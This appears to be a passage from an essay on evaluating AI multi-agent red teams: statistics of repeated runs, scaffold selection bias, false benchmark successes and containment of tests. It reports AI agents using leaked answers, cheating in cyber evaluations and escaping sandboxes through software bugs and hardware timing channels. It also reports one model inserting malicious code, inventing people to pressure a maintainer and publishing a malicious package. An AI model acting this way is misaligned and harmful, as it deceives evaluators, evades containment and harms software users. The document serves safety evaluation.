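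To measure how much performance their elicitation of a multi-agent red team has missed, evaluators could run a bounty that fixes the model, the token budget and the practice network, and lets entrants change only the scaffold. If the evaluators' own team succeeds 20% of the time and the best outside team 50%, the in-house elicitation was clearly inadequate. If 30 serious entrants all do worse than the evaluators, that is much better evidence that elicitation was good enough than the evaluators' own failure to improve. Governments have shown some interest in such bounties. In November 2024, AISI offered one for new agent scaffolds as well as new tests.

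Public benchmarks can show that a model was under-elicited without a contest. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, Anthropic reported 68.0% for a single Opus 4.6 agent with general prompts, while a multi-agent system called WebTactix had reached 74.3%. Anthropic warns that the two are not directly comparable, and many of the top systems use prompts written for particular websites. Anthropic also reported that at least one of five Opus 4.6 attempts succeeded on 74.0% of tasks. Opus 4.6 could therefore solve more tasks than a single attempt showed, and a scaffold that made five attempts and recognised the successful ones would do nearly as well as WebTactix.

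Outsiders can check elicitation only if they have access to the model. In September 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* described reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute before US authorities had tested them. In October, a British minister said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Elicitation reports should state whether an outside team had access, and for how long.

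### How much can failures rule out?

If a team's true success rate is $p$, the chance that it fails in all of $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs, all failures | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A red team that fails in all ten of its runs could still have a true success rate of one in four. After 30 straight failures, the rate could still be close to 10%, which would be enough for an attacker with many targets. These are upper limits at 95% confidence, and for 30 runs or more, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a close approximation.

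The limit applies only to the scaffold, token budget and network that the evaluators used. It also assumes that the runs are independent. If 30 runs have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to only about 4.4 independent runs under the effective sample size formula given earlier, and the upper limit rises from 10% to roughly 50%.

If evaluators use 30 runs to try ten scaffolds three times each and see no successes, the upper limit on any one scaffold's success rate is 63%. But this search would probably have found a very good scaffold, since one that worked half the time would have only a 12.5% chance of failing all three runs. A sensible plan is to try many scaffolds briefly and then run the most promising one many times. UK AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments similarly includes a pilot study.

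One success in 30 attempts shows that the team can do the task, but gives only a rough estimate of how often it will succeed. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 17%. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a success conclusively establishes a capability, but only in the context of the test. Evaluators can use statistics to predict results on similar tasks, but a real network may differ from the test in ways that matter.

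Evaluators should also decide in advance when to stop. If they run a team until it first succeeds and estimate its success rate as one divided by the number of runs, a team with a true rate of 10% will get an average estimate of 26%, because an early lucky success ends the test. They can avoid this by fixing the number of runs, or by using a stopping rule based on precision and accounting for that rule in the analysis. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues a test where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough.

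### The best of many scores

Trying many scaffolds makes evaluators less likely to underestimate a team, but more likely to overestimate it if they report the best score. Suppose five scaffolds all have a true success rate of 20%, and evaluators run each one ten times. The best of the five scores will average 35% by chance. With 20 such scaffolds, the best score will average 45%.

The remedy is to choose a scaffold on one set of runs and measure it on another. Fresh runs on the same network remove the effect of luck, but not the effect of tailoring, such as a prompt that tells agents to check old backup servers because the practice network happens to have one. To remove the effect of tailoring, evaluators need held-out tasks, which nobody used while building or choosing the scaffold.

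Evaluators can distinguish luck from overfitting by testing the chosen scaffold in fresh runs on the same network and on a new one. If the scaffold scored 45% when they chose it and scores 20% in fresh runs on the same network, most of the difference was probably luck. If it still scores 45% on the same network but only 20% on the new one, they probably fitted the scaffold to the old network. Networks can also differ in difficulty, so evaluators should run a simple reference scaffold on both.

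In its protocol, UK AISI asks researchers to keep test data from leaking into development and to report negative results. Without those results, readers don't know how many other scores there were and can't judge how much luck went into the best one.

Developers sometimes deliberately accept an upward bias. In its tests of dangerous abilities, Anthropic ran several versions of Opus 4.6 from different points in training, including some helpful-only ones, and used the highest scores from any of them. This tends to overstate what the released model can do. That is the safer mistake when deciding on safeguards, but the method would be a poor way to compare two scaffolds.

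Comparing a team with the best of several single-agent set-ups can also make the team's advantage look too small, because luck may have raised the highest single-agent score. On DeepSearchQA, where agents have to compile complete lists of answers, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 team scored 92.5% and the best of several single-agent set-ups scored 91.3%. Each figure came from one run, so the true difference could be larger than 1.2 points or could be zero.

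### False successes

A multi-agent team may also score points for tasks it didn't really do. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp results for Opus 4.6 after an improved detector found answers that agents had reached in unintended ways, such as from solutions leaked online. On the 1,266 questions, the detector flagged 11 answers from the multi-agent team and three from the best single agent.

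The teams' 11 cases and the single agent's 3 aren't comparable, because the single agent's count excludes cases that an earlier detector had already caught. The counts therefore don't show that teams are almost four times as likely to find such shortcuts. Even if the counts were comparable, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 6% of the time if teams and single agents were equally likely to find them.

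The problem is still likely to grow with team size. If each agent has a 0.5% chance of finding a leaked answer, at least one of ten will find it about 5% of the time, and that agent can then share it with the whole team in a single message. The lead may not know the answer came from a leak, because a subagent can report it as an ordinary finding. Evaluators should therefore trace a winning answer back to the agent that first produced it.

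Anthropic handled the two sets of flagged answers differently. It blocked the leaks and reran the team on its 11 flagged questions, and the team got eight right. It marked the single agent's three flagged answers as wrong without a rerun. Both sides happened to lose three answers, so both scores fell by 0.24 points and the team's lead stayed at 2.8 points. If Anthropic had marked all 11 of the team's answers as wrong, the lead would have shrunk to 2.2 points. Rerunning is fairer, since an agent that found a leak might have solved the problem without it, but both sides should get the same treatment.

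False successes are also common in security tests. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of its test environment and copied answers from GitHub.

A success by an unexpected route can still be valid. If a team gets into a practice network through a server that the designers forgot to secure, a real attacker might find a similar mistake in a real network. That success counts, although it may be weak evidence of how the team would do against a better defended target. If the team reads the answer from the grading software, it has attacked the test instead of the target, because a real victim's network has no equivalent. Evaluators can publish the raw score and a score that excludes such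 runs, then close the hole and run the team again.

### What the rules ask

The European Commission's voluntary code of practice asks signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and sandbagging. Its examples include changing the amount of computation available during a test, adding scaffolds and tools, and fine-tuning.

The code commits developers to matching the relevant misuse actors, but doesn't prescribe a particular team scaffold. Developers worried about state-backed hackers arguably need one to meet that commitment, since GTG-1002 already had one in 2025.

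Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 shows a developer applying its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic could easily rule out the next level of risk from automated AI research if a model scored below certain benchmark thresholds, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. Anthropic still ruled out that level of risk, relying mainly on a survey of its employees and on impressions of the model's work on long tasks. That judgment may have been reasonable, but outsiders can't check it as they could check a score. Better elicitation will tend to push more models past such thresholds, so developers will need harder tests and clearer rules for what to do when a model passes them.

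National institutes are still working out their testing methods. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project by institutes and government offices from countries including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the UK, along with the European Commission. The participants treated the results as secondary to learning how to test agents. In the part on fraud and leaks of private information, two models worked as agents in a simple scaffold with simulated tools, and two other models and human annotators judged them.

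The human annotators could mark a run as "not applicable" if a technical failure made it impossible to judge, but the judging models could not. In a multi-agent test, where lost messages and crashes are common, a judge without that option might count many broken runs as evidence about the agents. The exercise also set no standard for how well evaluators must equip a team.

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), AISI writes that it hopes to help establish good practice that could later inform technical standards. It doesn't seek to impose requirements on developers.

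Published tests of teams are still rare. Anderson's August 2026 count of such tests in system cards was slightly too low, since the cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 also included tests of teams searching the web. But the Opus 4.6 team tests appear in the card's chapter on general capabilities and measure how well agents find information, not whether they could do harm together. Anthropic and OpenAI have released more models since August, so the count may also be out of date.

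### The cost and danger of stronger tests

Doing all this properly is expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on *Zero Energy* cost about $2.30 per million tokens, so a run with ten agents using 100 million tokens each would cost about $2,300, and 30 runs would cost $69,000. Adding two baselines, a single agent and ten separate agents, each with the same total budget, would raise the total to about $207,000 for one scaffold on one network. Evaluators who can't afford this could run the full set of baselines on a smaller network and test only the best scaffold on the largest one.

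The greater difficulty is that good elicitation creates dangerous conditions. Evaluators switch off filters, choose models that don't refuse, and give agents hard tasks, powerful tools and days to work. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful outside the test in each run, a test with ten agents and 30 runs has a 26% chance of this happening at least once. The chance could be higher for a real team, because an agent that finds a way out of the test can tell the others.

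In AISI's July 2026 tests, described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It noticed because its security staff saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and it stopped every run within about an hour.

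AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI resumed most of its testing at the start of October, after tightening control of internet access, adding real-time monitoring, and reconsidering how it designs tests and their environments. It had also promised to check that agents can solve each task by the intended route, which is a sensible safety measure because agents given impossible tasks often look for other ways to succeed.

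InfoCom describes an open letter whose 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, ask organisations to keep models with hacking abilities offline by default. They also want an international body for containment standards and public records of failures. In one of the incidents behind the letter, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed.

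Sealing a test environment is difficult even for a large developer. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 after one of them exploited a faulty setting to reach the internet. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, OpenAI then had its own agents try to break out, using hundreds of billions of tokens. Some escaped through a series of software bugs, and others sent signals between isolated machines by manipulating hardware timing. Such signals could also invalidate a baseline in which agents are meant to work without coordinating. METR and Redwood Research found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems.

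Containment can also weaken elicitation. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download the tools a real attacker would have. Without it, a team may fail because it can't get a common program, and evaluators may mistake this for a lack of skill. They can reduce this risk by putting copies of likely tools inside the sealed network. OpenAI uses a stored version of the web for training, and evaluators could use a similar copy in tests.

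Evaluators can estimate how much the sealed environment still lowers a team's scores by running the same team on harmless tasks with and without live internet access. If the team finds the fault in a broken computer network 70% of the time with internet access and 50% with only the stored copies, the sealed environment is probably lowering its scores on attacks too. The evaluators should then look at which tools and pages the successful agents used, add them to the stored copies, and repeat the comparison before running the attack.
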